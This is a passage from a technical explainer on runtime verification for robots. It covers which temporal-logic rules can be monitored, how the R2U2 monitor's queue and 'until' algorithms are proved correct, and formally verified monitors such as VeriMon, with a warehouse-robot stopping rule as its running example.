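Joining two weakly monitorable rules with "and" can also produce a rule that is not weakly monitorable. For example, one rule might be "the robot is stopped at the next sample, or it returns to its charger infinitely often", and the other the same rule with "moving" instead of "stopped". The first rule is confirmed if the next sample shows the robot stopped, and the second if it shows the robot moving, so both are weakly monitorable. No sample shows the robot both stopped and moving, so together the rules require it to return to the charger infinitely often, and no finite trace can show whether it does. Amjad and colleagues use a pair of this form to show that "and" does not preserve weak monitorability. Under the definition of Bauer and colleagues, however, joining any finite number of monitorable rules with "and"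 gives a monitorable rule.

A time limit on the whole rule is enough to make it strongly monitorable. With the bound G[0,287999] for an eight-hour shift, the warehouse rule's last window closes at step 288,004, and by then the monitor has either found a violation or can confirm that there was none. This assumes that samples keep coming. If a trace may end at any point, the monitor must also reach a verdict on the empty trace. That verdict is irrevocable, so the monitor must give the same one on every other trace. Amjad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that only rules that are always true or always false are strongly monitorable in that setting.

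### Rules with time limits

Until 2025, nobody had worked out which formulas are monitorable in logics that measure time. Amara and colleagues have since done so for a new timed logic that can express everything in MTL and more, and they also provide programs that translate MTL formulas into it and the monitorable ones into monitors. From this they derive a simple test for MTL. Write out the formula with only "until", "and" and "not", find every "until" without a time constraint, and count the negations it stands under:

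- If every count is odd, a monitor can catch every violation.
- If every count is even, a monitor can catch every satisfaction.

"Always φ" is short for ¬(true U ¬φ), so its "until" is under one negation. This is the only unconstrained "until" in the warehouse rule, because the inner F[0,5] has a deadline. Since the number of negations is odd, a monitor can detect every violation. Without the deadline, "eventually stopped" adds a second unconstrained "until" under an even number of negations, so the formula fails both tests.

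If the engineers limit that version to a single shift, only the inner "until" is unconstrained. A monitor can then confirm the rule once the shift is over and the robot has stopped after the last "near" sample. It still can't refute the rule, because the robot could still stop the following week. If both operators have time limits, the formula has no unconstrained "until" and passes both tests.

For these results, Amara and colleagues require time to keep advancing without limit. Otherwise a trace could contain infinitely many events in the first tenth of a second, and a half-second window would never end. A robot that samples at a fixed rate meets this condition for as long as it runs.

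### Weaker answers for unmonitorable rules

Some widely used specification patterns are unmonitorable. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) reports that 44% of the formulas in the experiment by Bauer and colleagues have at least one "ugly" prefix, after which no verdict can ever come. These formulas can include rules like the rover's, for which a monitor is useful on some runs. They also came from a survey of software specifications in LTL, without time limits, so the figure doesn't mean that monitors are useless for 44% of the rules that robots need.

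Mascle and colleagues respond by using robust LTL (rLTL), which distinguishes degrees of violation. Its value for "always p" consists of four bits, which answer four questions:

1. Does p hold at every step?
2. Does p hold at every step from some point on?
3. Does p hold infinitely often?
4. Does p hold at least once?

A "yes" to one question implies a "yes" to all the later ones, so only five combinations of answers are possible, from 1111 to 0000. The monitor reports each bit as 1, 0 or undecided. In one example, a drone should remain stable throughout its mission but wobbles during take-off. An LTL monitor reports a violation and gives no further information for the rest of the flight. The robust monitor also reports that the drone has since been stable at least once.

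rLTL may be of greater benefit for rules with assumptions, such as "if people always wear their tags, the robot always keeps its distance". In LTL, a single sample with a missing tag makes this rule vacuously true, whatever the robot does. rLTL also requires that if people wear their tags at all but finitely many steps, the robot keeps its distance at all but finitely many steps.

All the formulas in the experiment are monitorable under rLTL, and the monitors have the same doubly exponential size bound as before. But some of the definite answers concern much weaker properties than the rule the engineers wrote. For G(near → F stopped), a single sample with nobody near settles the fourth bit as 1, because the "if … then" has held at least once. The first bit, which corresponds to the engineers' rule, stays undecided forever, as do the second and third, which depend on what happens in the long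 run. A formula can also be monitorable under LTL but not under rLTL, or the other way round. Engineers also have to learn new rules of logic. For example, negating a formula twice can change its value, because rLTL negation treats every value below 1111 as a violation.

In separate work, Bauer and colleagues proposed another approach, a logic called RV-LTL. When LTL3 gives no definite verdict, RV-LTL gives a provisional one by treating the trace so far as complete. On run A, its provisional verdict on G(near → F stopped) is "satisfied" at steps 0 to 2, "violated" at steps 3 to 6, and "satisfied" again from step 7. An operator could use this verdict as a status display, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the run. Amjad and colleagues point out that the provisional verdict can depend entirely on when someone checks it. For example, if a light must be on infinitely often and flashes steadily,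 the verdict changes with every flash.

### Monitors as processes

So far, we have treated a monitor as a function from traces to verdicts. A real monitor is a program that runs beside the robot, and unlike a function, it might slow the robot down or give different verdicts on the same trace. Francalanza and colleagues therefore describe monitors as processes in a small formal language and define what happens when one runs together with a system.

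A monitor in this language can end in one of three verdicts: *yes*, *no* or *end*, which means that it has stopped without a result. It can wait for an action and then continue, choose between two continuations, or repeat itself. Suppose the warehouse robot must never pick up a second item before it has dropped the first. A monitor for this is:

rec x. pick.(drop.x + pick.no)

The monitor waits for a pick-up. If a drop follows, it returns to the start, and if another pick-up follows, it reports *no*. The language's rules make verdicts irrevocable, because a monitor that has reached one can read further actions but cannot change its verdict. Other rules govern how the monitor and robot run together, and they let the robot perform an action only if it could have done so without the monitor.

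The language also permits bad monitors, such as *pick.yes + pick.no*, which may accept or reject the same pick-up. According to Francalanza and colleagues, the requirements one may place on a monitor under any specification logic include determinism, meaning that the same observations always give the same verdict, and passivity, meaning that the monitor does not interfere with the system.

The specifications come from a logic that describes what a system can do, not only what it does in one run. The formula [pick]φ means that after any pick-up the robot can make, φ holds, and "ff" is always false, so [pick]ff means that the robot cannot pick anything up. The rule against double pick-ups becomes:

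max X. [pick]([drop]X ∧ [pick]ff)

Here "max X" lets the formula refer to itself, so the rule applies again after every drop. The monitor has the same structure as the formula, with *no* where the formula has "ff", an action where it has a box, and a repetition where it has "max X". Proving the monitor correct means showing that it reports *no* only for robots that violate the formula, and that it can detect every robot that does. A robot that can pick up two items violates the formula even if it doesn't pick up two in a particular run, but the monitor can detect the violation only in a run where it does.

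*If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb) cites a theorem that a monitor of a single run can catch the violations of a formula exactly when the formula is equivalent to one built from "true", "false", boxes, "and" and "max". This excludes many formulas with "or". One example is the requirement that a server in its starting state must not be able both to receive a query and to close the connection. Each run begins with only one of these actions, so it can't show that the other was also possible.

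Two runs can reveal a violation if one starts with a query and the other with a closed connection. Achilleos and colleagues therefore let the monitor collect traces from repeated runs of the same system, and show how to work out from a formula how many runs it needs. Repetition is less conclusive when the forbidden choice comes later. Suppose that after a query the server must not be able both to answer and to allocate more memory. If a query is followed by an answer in one run and by an allocation in another, the server may have been in a different internal state each time. The two runs prove a violation only if a query always leads to the same state. The monitor can't observe whether it does, so the engineers have to know.

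## How is a monitoring algorithm proved correct?

An engineer can check the warehouse monitor by hand because it has only one counter for one rule. A general-purpose monitor has to give correct verdicts for any formula its users load and any trace. No test suite covers every case, so its designers need to prove the algorithm correct. R2U2, the MLTL monitor that the Lunar Gateway team runs, is a useful example because its developers at Iowa State University have published the algorithms, the proofs and the mistakes they found along the way.

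### A monitor in a robot's knee

R2U2 stands for "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit". Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) report in *R2U2 Playground* that it has been deployed on aircraft, spacecraft and robots. In 2019, an Iowa State student team's rocket crashed at a competition because its air brakes engaged before the motor burnt out. The team then turned to R2U2. *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System* describes how the monitor fits on the small Arduino microcontroller that operates the brakes.

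The best-documented deployment is on Robonaut2. Its knee has two joint position sensors and an encoder that measures the motor's rotation. Sometimes a position sensor started up about 120 degrees off. The control system treated the error as a dangerously high force and froze the robot until ground control had found the cause. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues used R2U2 to work out which sensor was at fault (*Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*). They had to fit it into the unused part of a programmable chip beside the joint, where it raised memory use from 2 to 27 of the 32 blocks.

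The team's first specification attributed the fault to whichever position sensor disagreed with the encoder. Then a Robonaut2 on the ground developed the fault, and the recording showed the encoder itself jumping to an impossible 998 radians. The team rewrote the specification to identify the sensor that had jumped at the same moment. When they replayed the recorded faults through real hardware, the monitor detected the fault and raised no false alarms in normal operation. Proving R2U2 correct would not have exposed the mistake in the first specification.

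### From a formula to a tree of queues

R2U2 evaluates its formula separately for every step of the trace, so the warehouse engineers can drop the outer "always". They can load `near → F[0,5] stopped` and treat every "false" as a violation.

A separate program, the compiler C2PO, breaks the formula into its parts and arranges them as a tree. R2U2 has no instruction for "if … then" or "eventually", so C2PO rewrites the formula as ¬near ∨ (true U[0,5] stopped). The tree has "or" at the top, with "not near" and the "until" below it, and *near* and *stopped* among the leaves. At each time step, R2U2 evaluates the tree from the leaves up.

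Each node writes its verdicts to a queue, and the node above reads them from it. Each entry pairs a verdict with a timestamp and applies to every step since the previous entry. In R2U2's documentation, for example, a queue holds (true, 3) and (false, 7), which means that the subformula is false from step 4 to step 7. If "false" arrives for step 8, R2U2 changes the last entry to (false, 8) instead of adding another. The final output has the same form. In an example from R2U2's code repository, the lines "0:7,T" and "0:11,F" mean that formula 0 is true up to step 7 and false from step 8 to step 11.

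In run B, where the robot brakes too gently, nobody is near at steps 0 to 2, so the "or" node immediately outputs "true" for each step. From step 3 on, a person is near, so the verdict depends on the "until" node. The robot still hasn't stopped at step 8, so the "until" node outputs "false" for step 3, and so does the "or" node. The robot has stopped at step 9, so the "until" node outputs (true, 9), which gives its verdict for all of steps 4 to 9.

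The queues are circular buffers with a fixed number of slots, because small devices have little memory to spare. A node may have to keep its verdicts until the other input of its parent catches up. The required number of slots is:

max(longest delay of the other input − shortest delay of this node, 0) + 1

The "not near" node produces its verdict immediately, while the "until" node may need five more steps, so the queue for "not near" needs six slots. That queue would use all six if the person crossed the 1.5-metre line between every pair of samples. The queues for *near*, *stopped* and the "until" node need one slot each.

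### The algorithm for "until"

Kempa and colleagues' algorithm for "until" gave a verdict only when it had values for both sides of the formula. Aurandt and colleagues rewrote it for their Rust version to give a verdict from one side whenever the semantics allows. For example, *stopped* U[a,b] *clear* is true if the aisle is clear at the first step of the window and false if the aisle is clear at none of its steps, regardless of the value of *stopped*.

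The node remembers two numbers. One is p, the last step for which it has reported a verdict, which starts at −1. The other is n, the next step for which it needs input, which starts at a. It then follows these rules:

1. If *clear* is true from step n to step t, report "true" for every unreported step up to t − a.
2. If *clear* and *stopped* are both false from step n to step m, report "false" for every unreported step up to m − a.
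3. If *clear* has been false throughout the window of step p + 1, report "false" for that step and for any later step whose window has also ended.
4. Otherwise, report nothing.

After each report the node updates p. It also moves n past the steps for which it needs no more input.

Suppose the robot stands in front of an aisle that becomes clear at step 3, and the formula is *stopped* U[0,2] *clear*. The table shows p and n after each step.

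| Step that arrives | *stopped* | *clear* | Report | p | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | none | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | true | false | none | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | true | false | "false" for step 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | true or false | true | "true" for steps 1 to 3 | 3 | 4 |

The window for step 0 covers steps 0 to 2. After step 1 the node waits because the aisle could still become clear in time. At step 2 the window closes and rule 3 applies. At step 3, rule 1 settles steps 1, 2 and 3. The aisle is clear within the windows of steps 1 and 2, and the robot has stood still since each of those steps. For step 3, the robot need not have stood still earlier because the aisle is already clear when the window opens.

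### Both directions of the proof

For *stopped* U[a,b] *clear*, the correctness theorem states that the node reports a verdict when it has sufficient data, and that for every step i ≥ 0:

the node reports "true" for step i ⇔ π, i ⊨ *stopped* U[a,b] *clear*

The proof assumes that the node's two inputs are correct. The leaves only pass on observations, so if every type of node has such a theorem, correctness extends from the leaves up through the tree to the whole formula. A few proofs, one for each type of node, can therefore cover every formula that users might load.

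One direction of the proof shows that the node's reports are correct. Suppose the node has just reported "true" for step i under rule 1, so *clear* is true at step n. If the window of step i opens at n or later, *clear* is true at the first step of the window, and the formula holds. If the window opened earlier, the node has already passed the steps between the opening and n. It passes a step only if the robot was stopped there, since otherwise rule 2 would already have decided the result for step i. So the robot stood still until the aisle was clear.

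The proof must still show that n lies inside the window. If the window had closed before n, the aisle would not have been clear at any step in the window, and the monitor would already have reported "false" for step i under rule 3.

The reports of "false" are easier to justify. Under rule 2, the aisle has not been clear at any point since the window opened and the robot is now moving, so a clear aisle later in the window would come too late. Under rule 3, the window has closed without the aisle being clear.

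For the other direction, suppose the formula is true at step i. The node can't report "false", as the first half of the proof has shown, but it might never report anything. Aurandt and colleagues rule this out by going through the combinations of entries that the two queues can contain. The node reports nothing in three cases:

- Neither queue has anything new.
- There is news about *stopped* but none about *clear*. The aisle may turn out to be clear, in which case the robot's movement at that step doesn't matter.
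- The aisle has not been clear so far, its window is still open, and the robot is stopped or the node does not yet know whether it is. The aisle may still clear in time.

In the example, the node waits at steps 0 and 1 for the last of these reasons. None of the three cases can continue forever, because every MLTL window has a final step. Once the node has received both inputs up to that step, a rule applies and it reports "true".

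Together the two directions make the node sound and ensure that it eventually gives a verdict for every step. They do not make the whole monitor complete in the strict sense, which requires each verdict to come as early as possible. For example, "the robot is stopped at the next step, or it is not" is always true, but unless C2PO simplifies the formula first, the "or" node waits for the next sample because neither of its inputs has a verdict yet. R2U2 still reports every violation of such combined formulas, though sometimes later than the earliest point the semantics allows.

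### The errors in the queues

A node's proof also depends on the queues, since a correct rule gives wrong verdicts if it reads the wrong entry. Kempa and colleagues published the queue operations without a proof. They wrote that the correctness of their simplest operators "follows immediately" from reading and writing the queues.

Aurandt and colleagues found several errors in the operations when they tried to supply the missing proof. Each queue has a write pointer, which marks the slot to fill next, and a read pointer for each node that reads from it. The old read operation returned "empty" whenever the two pointers marked the same slot. The pointers always mark the same slot in a one-slot queue, so the reading node never received anything. In the warehouse tree, the queues for *near* and *stopped* have one slot each. With the old read operation and the calculated queue sizes, no observation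 would get past the leaves, and the monitor would report nothing even if the robot missed every deadline.

Later releases fixed some of the errors. Version 3.0 still needed two more slots in every queue than the formula gives, which masked a remaining fault. Aurandt and colleagues corrected the operations and proved that a read returns the right verdict for the right steps. They could then remove the extra slots, which helped reduce total queue memory by a factor of 1.5 to 3 on their benchmarks.

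The older proof for "until" did not rule out this kind of failure. Kempa and colleagues compared their algorithm with an earlier one and argued that the two could never give different verdicts. They concluded that the theorem holds if the new algorithm always gives a verdict eventually, but they did not prove that it does, and a node that reads from a permanently "empty" queue never gives one.

### Checking the Rust code

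A program can contain errors even if its algorithm is correct. The earlier software version of R2U2 was written in C, which allows a program to read or write past the end of an array. Aurandt and colleagues translated it by hand into the safe part of Rust, which prevents such errors, and then checked much of the translation with a tool called Verus.

In Verus, the programmer writes a contract next to each function, stating what must be true when the function starts and what it guarantees when it ends. Verus turns the code and its contract into logical conditions and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver proves the conditions, the guarantee holds for every permitted input, not just the tested ones.

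The contracts are 487 lines long and cover 25 operators, about half of those in R2U2. R2U2 has eight logical and temporal operators with their own algorithms, and 40 other operations for arithmetic, comparisons and the like.

Verus found several places where adding, subtracting or multiplying integers could overflow, producing a number too large or too small to store. In a release build, Rust wraps such a number round by default. If the warehouse software computed the robot's speed in integers, an overflow could turn a very high speed from positive to negative, and a negative speed counts as *stopped*. Aurandt and colleagues switched to arithmetic that stays at the largest or smallest value it can store. They also added a flag that signals an overflow, which helps only if other software reads it.

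Verus could not handle floating-point numbers, modulo operations or some of the references that Rust code uses to change data. The warehouse thresholds of 1.5 metres and 0.05 metres per second would normally be floating-point numbers, so the check would not cover the comparisons that produce *near* and *stopped*. The queue operations, which had the known errors, use modulo arithmetic to return from the last slot to the first, so they may be among the parts of R2U2 that Verus could check least. The check also did not cover C2PO, so even a correct R2U2 would monitor the wrong formula if C2PO compiled F[0,5] as F[0,6].

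The contracts for the temporal operators express the cases and claims of the handwritten proofs, so Verus establishes that the code does what those proofs describe. The handwritten proofs are still needed to show that this behaviour agrees with the semantics of MLTL.

### What a hand proof can miss

The published proofs contain several small mistakes. The proof for "and" omits the case in which one input is true and the other false, which the algorithm correctly reports as "false". The proof for "if and only if" at one point claims a verdict up to the later of two timestamps, although the inputs justify it only up to the earlier one, which the algorithm uses. In the proof for "release", the counterpart of "until" under negation, one of the waiting cases still has the truth values from the "until" proof, so the case as printed can't occur.

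These slips are harmless, but another, in the queue's write operation, would not be. Before adding an entry, the operation should compare the new verdict with the last one and merge them if they agree. A comment in the printed algorithm describes this comparison, but the line below it compares the last entry with the slot that the write pointer marks, which holds the oldest entry when the queue is full.

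Suppose a full queue of three slots holds "true" up to step 1, "false" for step 2 and "true" for step 3, and then "false" arrives for step 4. The oldest and last entries are both "true", so the printed operation overwrites the last entry with (false, 4). The queue now gives "false" for step 3, when the correct value is "true". The error may be only in the printed version, since the comment gives the right rule, but a reader can easily miss it by assuming the line does what the comment describes.

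The theorem also has to be read loosely. In the example above, the node never writes the pair (true, 1), because the pair (true, 3) covers step 1, so the theorem is false for that step if read literally.

The phrase "when sufficient data is available" leaves out a further assumption, that the new procedure is called enough times. Each call reads at most one entry from each queue. If data for the left side of an "until" arrives late, the right-hand queue may already contain two entries, "not clear" up to step 2 and "clear" at step 3. One call can use the first entry and end without a verdict, although the second would be enough to determine one. Kempa and colleagues' algorithm had a loop for such cases. In the new version, the surrounding program has to make the extra call, and the proof of the procedure alone can't show that the program does so.

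A proof assistant would not accept any of these gaps. Kosaian and colleagues found out how much a handwritten proof can leave out when they formalised another MLTL algorithm, formula progression, in Isabelle. Formula progression reads a trace one step at a time and rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For φ U[a,b] ψ, the rewriting has three cases:

- If a > 0, the window has not opened, so both bounds drop by one: φ U[a−1,b−1] ψ.
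- If a = 0 and b > 0, either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the rest must satisfy φ U[0,b−1] ψ.
- If a = b = 0, ψ must hold now.

On the earlier trace, this turns *stopped* U[0,2] *clear* into *stopped* U[0,1] *clear* after step 0, into *stopped* U[0,0] *clear* after step 1, and into "false" after step 2. An evaluation that starts at step 1 ends with "true" at step 3. Both results match R2U2's.

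The original paper on this algorithm proved three theorems and a corollary in a few lines each. The table compares them with the Isabelle versions.

| Statement | Original proof | Isabelle proof | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a trace in two parts gives the same result as processing it whole | 6 lines | about 135 lines | Proof of a step that the original took as true by definition |
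| The whole trace satisfies the formula exactly when the rest satisfies the rewritten formula | 5 lines | about 750 lines | The rest must contain at least one step |
| A trace satisfies the formula exactly when rewriting ends in "true" | 6 lines | about 1,000 lines | The trace must be long enough |
| A trace that satisfies the formula still does so after an extension | 3 lines | about 15 lines | The trace must be long enough |

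Without the corrections, the last three statements are false. For example, G[0,1] *stopped* requires the robot to be stopped at steps 0 and 1. If the log has a single sample, in which the robot is stopped, the formula is false because step 1 is missing. After rewriting, G[0,0] *stopped* remains to be checked on an empty log. MLTL counts "always" as true when the log ends before the window starts, so the rewritten formula is true, which contradicts the uncorrected second statement.

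G[1,1] *stopped* on the same log contradicts the other two. The formula is true because the log ends before step 1, but rewriting it leaves the requirement "stopped now" for the next sample instead of "true". If that sample shows the robot moving, the formula becomes false.

Kosaian and colleagues discovered the missing length condition while proving the simplest case of the third theorem, for formulas with "or". The original had omitted the details of this case. In Isabelle, they had to handle two formulas that are each undecided although at least one must be true, as in the example of a robot that either is or is not stopped at the next step. They fixed the theorem by requiring a minimum trace length, calculated from the formula. For *stopped* U[0,2] *clear*, the minimum is three samples. About 800 of the 1,000 lines establish the properties of this length.

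The original statements were wrong at the end of a log, where a programmer might well have relied on them. Formula progression is just as useful after the corrections, since monitors normally read long traces.

### Testing against a reference

In addition to the proofs and contracts, Aurandt and colleagues tested all their MLTL operators, using a strategy from Kempa's doctoral thesis to enumerate test cases. They call the tests exhaustive, but there are infinitely many formulas and traces, so the tests can be exhaustive only up to some limit. They are still valuable because they run the actual program, including the parts that Verus could not check.

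Testing a monitor also requires knowing the correct verdict for each test. Rozier (2017), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools*, points out that producing these verdicts means solving the monitoring problem itself, and suggests two ways around this. One is to run many monitors and assume that most of them are right, which fails if they share an error. The other is to start from the desired verdicts and construct a formula and a trace that produce them.

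The Isabelle formalisation offers a better reference. Isabelle can generate an executable program from the verified definition of formula progression, and Kosaian and colleagues say that validating tools is a main motivation for their work. A tester could generate random formulas and traces, run both programs on them and compare the outputs. The reference can be slow because it doesn't have to keep up with a robot.

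A tester comparing R2U2 with the reference should give the reference at least the minimum number of samples for each formula and ignore verdicts about steps too close to the end, because R2U2 assumes that the trace continues. The tester also has to expand R2U2's merged verdicts into one per step and evaluate the reference's output, which may be a combination of "true", "false", "not" and "or" instead of a single word. The comparison could catch an error in C2PO, provided that the reference receives the engineer's original formula and not the compiled one.

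Aurandt and colleagues mention the formalisation as a possible reference for future tests and hope eventually to formalise R2U2 itself in a proof assistant.

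## How does a proof reach the code that runs on the robot?

R2U2's developers proved their algorithms on paper and then used Verus contracts to check part of the Rust code against the proofs. To connect proof and program more closely, some groups write the monitor in a proof assistant and generate the program from it. Others generate the program with an unproved compiler and then prove that program correct, sometimes using annotations that the compiler adds. Another option is to leave the monitor unproved and check a proof of each verdict.

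All these methods assume that something, such as the compiler or the processor, works correctly. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must work correctly for a proof to apply to the running system.

### Generating a monitor from its proof

Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, describe VeriMon, a monitor that they wrote and proved correct in Isabelle. Its logic, MFOTL, extends MTL to events that carry data, so one formula can cover a whole fleet of warehouse robots. This formula describes a violation of the warehouse rule by robot r:

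near(r) ∧ ¬F[0,5] stopped(r)

VeriMon looks for every pair of step and robot that makes the formula true. Suppose robot A drives run A while robot B drives run B, and the time stamps count samples. Both robots have a person nearby at step 3, so VeriMon stores a table containing A and B. It collects the robots that have stopped since step 3 in a second table. Robot A enters this table at step 7, but robot B stops at step 9, which is too late. VeriMon then subtracts the second table from the first and reports that robot B broke the rule at step 3.

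The report comes at step 9, although the window closes at step 8, because VeriMon allows several log entries with the same time stamp. Until an entry with a later time stamp arrives, a second entry for step 8 could still show robot B standing still.

The tables must be finite, which limits the formulas that VeriMon accepts. It rejects ¬stopped(r) on its own because r could be any of infinitely many names that do not appear in the log. In the formula above, near(r) restricts r to the robots with someone nearby. VeriMon also rejects an "eventually" or "until" without a deadline.

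The proof rests on an invariant, a statement about the monitor's memory that stays true after every log entry. For φ U[a,b] ψ, VeriMon keeps two tables for each step k that it has not yet settled. The invariant requires them to contain exactly these robots:

- those for which φ has held at every step from k until now
- those for which ψ has held at some step in the window so far, with φ holding at every step from k until then

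Schneider and colleagues prove that the invariant holds when the monitor starts, and that if it holds before an entry arrives, it still holds afterwards. By induction, it holds for logs of any length.

The main theorem describes the output. Write V(u) for the set of verdicts due after the trace u. A step k and a robot r belong to V(u) if the monitor has finished evaluating step k and the formula is true there for r, however the trace continues. When a new entry x arrives, the monitor's output is exactly

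V(ux) \ V(u)

where the backslash means "without". The monitor therefore gives each verdict once, as soon as it is due, and gives no others.

A further lemma states that these verdicts are sound and "eventually complete". If the trace so far establishes that the formula is true for some step and robot, the monitor reports it after finitely many more entries. The lemma requires time stamps that never decrease and that grow without limit. If the robot's clock froze, the window would never close, and VeriMon could wait forever without contradicting the lemma.

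The definitions and proofs take about 3,000 lines of Isabelle. Isabelle generates about 2,800 lines of OCaml, a functional programming language, from them. Another 130 lines of OCaml, which are unverified, connect this code to parsers from MonPoly, an older monitor for the same logic.

Isabelle's reliability depends mostly on a small kernel. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) explains that Isabelle represents theorems as a data type that a program can build only from the kernel's axioms and inference rules. Code generation uses a thin layer of rewriting to turn the definitions into a program. The kernel checks theorems about the definitions but not the generated program, so the code generator must be trusted too. Kosaian and colleagues use the same generator for their executable version of formula progression.

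### Speed and a richer logic

VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second on a formula with both past and future operators, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. A warehouse robot that reports *near* and *stopped* ten times a second produces at most 20 events a second. At VeriMon's measured rate, one computer could monitor about 200 robots.

Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, extended VeriMon to VeriMon+, which adds regular expressions, sums and averages. They also replaced slow parts of the algorithm. For example, VeriMon recombines all the tables in a time window at every step, whereas VeriMon+ remembers the latest time at which each item occurred in the window. To prove the faster version correct, they showed that its memory always represents the same information as the old tables, so most of the earlier proof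 still applied.

The monitors' relative speed depends heavily on the formula. At an event rate of 1,000, MonPoly took about 15 times as long as VeriMon+ on one test formula and about twice as long on another. On a third formula, VeriMon+ took 30 times as long as MonPoly at the lowest event rate and timed out at higher ones. On a formula without data, VeriMon+ took more than 100 times as long as Hydra, a specialised monitor. The warehouse rule for a single robot has no data either, but any of these monitors can probably handle ten samples a second.

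VeriMon+ can also compare floating-point numbers, so it could evaluate the threshold of 0.05 metres per second for *stopped* itself. However, its semantics ranks every integer below every floating-point number so that any two values can be compared. If a sensor driver sent a speed of one metre per second as the integer 1, then 1 ≤ 0.05 would be true and the robot would count as stopped. The parser might reject mixed types, and engineers can write a type conversion into the formula. The correctness proof would not catch the error, because the monitor would be computing exactly what its semantics defines.

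*Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022) adds definitions that refer to themselves. Engineers could then define a robot as held up if it is behind a stopped robot or was behind a held-up robot at the previous sample. The extended proof had to cover how such definitions interact with operators that refer to the future.

Developers have generated OCaml code for other monitors in the same way. Aurandt and colleagues list Vydra, which was also developed in Isabelle, and two monitors developed in the proof assistant Coq. Chattopadhyay and Mamouras used Coq for a version of MTL with quantitative semantics. The proof for such a monitor has to cover the score it computes, such as the robustness of −0.05 for run B. VeriMon's theorem covers every formula VeriMon accepts, whereas Schneider and colleagues note that users of an older Coq framework, which generated monitors for regular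 expressions, had to prove each monitor correct by hand.

Aurandt and colleagues object that developers seldom deploy systems in OCaml, Haskell or Scala, and that generated code may lack the optimisations a programmer would make. Many small controllers also run without an operating system, so R2U2 uses a restricted form of Rust. VeriMon seems better suited to a warehouse server or to analysing recorded logs than to the controller in a robot's knee joint.

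### Errors that VeriMon revealed

Schneider and colleagues also used VeriMon as a reference for testing faster monitors. They generated random formulas with two to five operators and up to six variables. For each combination of number of operators and number of variables, they tried 1,000 formulas on four traces each. They compared VeriMon's output with that of MonPoly and DejaVu, a monitor for past-time formulas.

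The tests revealed two errors in MonPoly. It sometimes reported a violation at a position after the end of the log. It also mishandled formulas of the form α ∧ ¬(β S α), where S means "since", if the variables appeared in a different order in the two copies of α. Such formulas triggered a heavily optimised part of the program.

DejaVu differed from the standard semantics on formulas with equalities, such as ¬∃x. (x = 24 ∧ ¬P(x)), which means that 24 has property P. If P means "has sent a heartbeat", the formula is a rule for detecting a dead robot, because it requires robot 24 to have sent one. But DejaVu checked only values that had appeared in the log. If robot 24 had been silent from the start, DejaVu found no x equal to 24 and reported no violation.

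Basin and colleagues later found more errors in MonPoly, including one in an optimised algorithm for minimum and maximum values, which updated its results incorrectly when old events left the time window. Hydra's output mostly matched that of VeriMon+, but at the end of a log it sometimes did not output a verdict that the log already determined.

The comparisons with MonPoly cannot reveal parsing errors, since VeriMon and VeriMon+ use MonPoly's parser.

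### Proving each generated program

Copilot is a monitoring language that compiles to C, which many embedded systems can run. According to *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020), Copilot's older tools could prove that the C code was free of various arithmetic errors. The tools could also check outputs up to a fixed trace length, but they could not prove the outputs correct for traces of every length.

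Copilot's developers have since added CopilotVerifier. According to Aurandt and colleagues, it generates queries for an SMT solver to prove that the specification and the C monitor are bisimilar, meaning they behave alike step by step.

A proof of this kind pairs states of the specification with states of the program. For the warehouse monitor, the specification's state might be the number of samples since a person came near without the robot stopping, and the program's state the contents of a variable in memory. The proof has to establish two things:

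- The specification and the program start in paired states.
- From any paired states, the same sample leads to the same output and to paired states again.

By induction, the outputs agree on traces of any length. The solver only has to check single steps, looking for a pair of states and a sample that break the second condition. Suppose the compiler stored the counter in two bits, so it went from three back to zero. The solver could find the state in which the counter is three and the robot is still moving. After one more sample, the specification's counter is four and the program's counter is zero, so the proof fails.

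An error in the specification carries over into the C program, and the proof still succeeds. Each proof covers only one program, so an engineer who changes the deadline has to run the verifier again. R2U2 can load new formulas without a new proof because it is an interpreter, a program that reads the specification while it runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues consider interpreters especially hard to verify because they are much more complex than a program compiled from one specification.

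*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) describes NuRV, a tool that can output a monitor in the input language of a model checker, so that the model checker can verify the monitor's behaviour. NuRV also generates monitors in ordinary programming languages. A proof about the model-checker version applies to this code only if NuRV translates the monitor correctly into both forms.

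### Generating the annotations with the code

Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote a compiler that translates Lola specifications into Rust and adds the annotations needed for a proof. Prusti, the Rust front end of the Viper verification toolkit, then checks the code with the SMT solver Z3, much as Verus does.

The simplest example is a monitor that raises an alarm if a drone's previous, current and next altitude readings are all below 200. The specification uses zero for readings missing at the start and end, and the compiler writes separate code for the start, the end and the main loop. All three readings exist in the main loop, so the code there doesn't have to check for missing ones.

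This program is hard to relate to Lola's semantics because the semantics defines outputs in terms of complete streams, while the program keeps only the few values it still needs. The warehouse counter, for example, takes 288,000 values in an eight-hour shift, but the program needs only the previous one.

For the proof, the compiler adds a "ghost memory" that stores every value the monitor has received or computed. The monitor writes to this memory but never reads from it, so the developers can remove it after the proof without changing what the monitor does.

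The main invariant states that the working memory always matches the most recent part of the ghost memory. If the program keeps μ(s) values of a stream s, and position 0 is the latest, then

m_s[i] = g_s[i] for 0 ≤ i < μ(s)

where m is the working memory and g the ghost memory. Prusti checks that this holds when the loop starts and after each pass. Other annotations require each new value to be the one that the specification's expression gives. Together they ensure that the alarms agree with Lola's semantics. Prusti also checks that the program terminates and has no memory faults.

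Such a proof would catch a program that evaluates its streams in the wrong order. If the warehouse alarm depends on the current value of the counter, but the program computes the alarm before updating the counter, it would report run B's violation at step 9 instead of step 8.

The compiler needs less than ten milliseconds, but the verification takes much longer.

| Specification | Outcome | Time for successful runs | Memory |
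|---|---|---|---|
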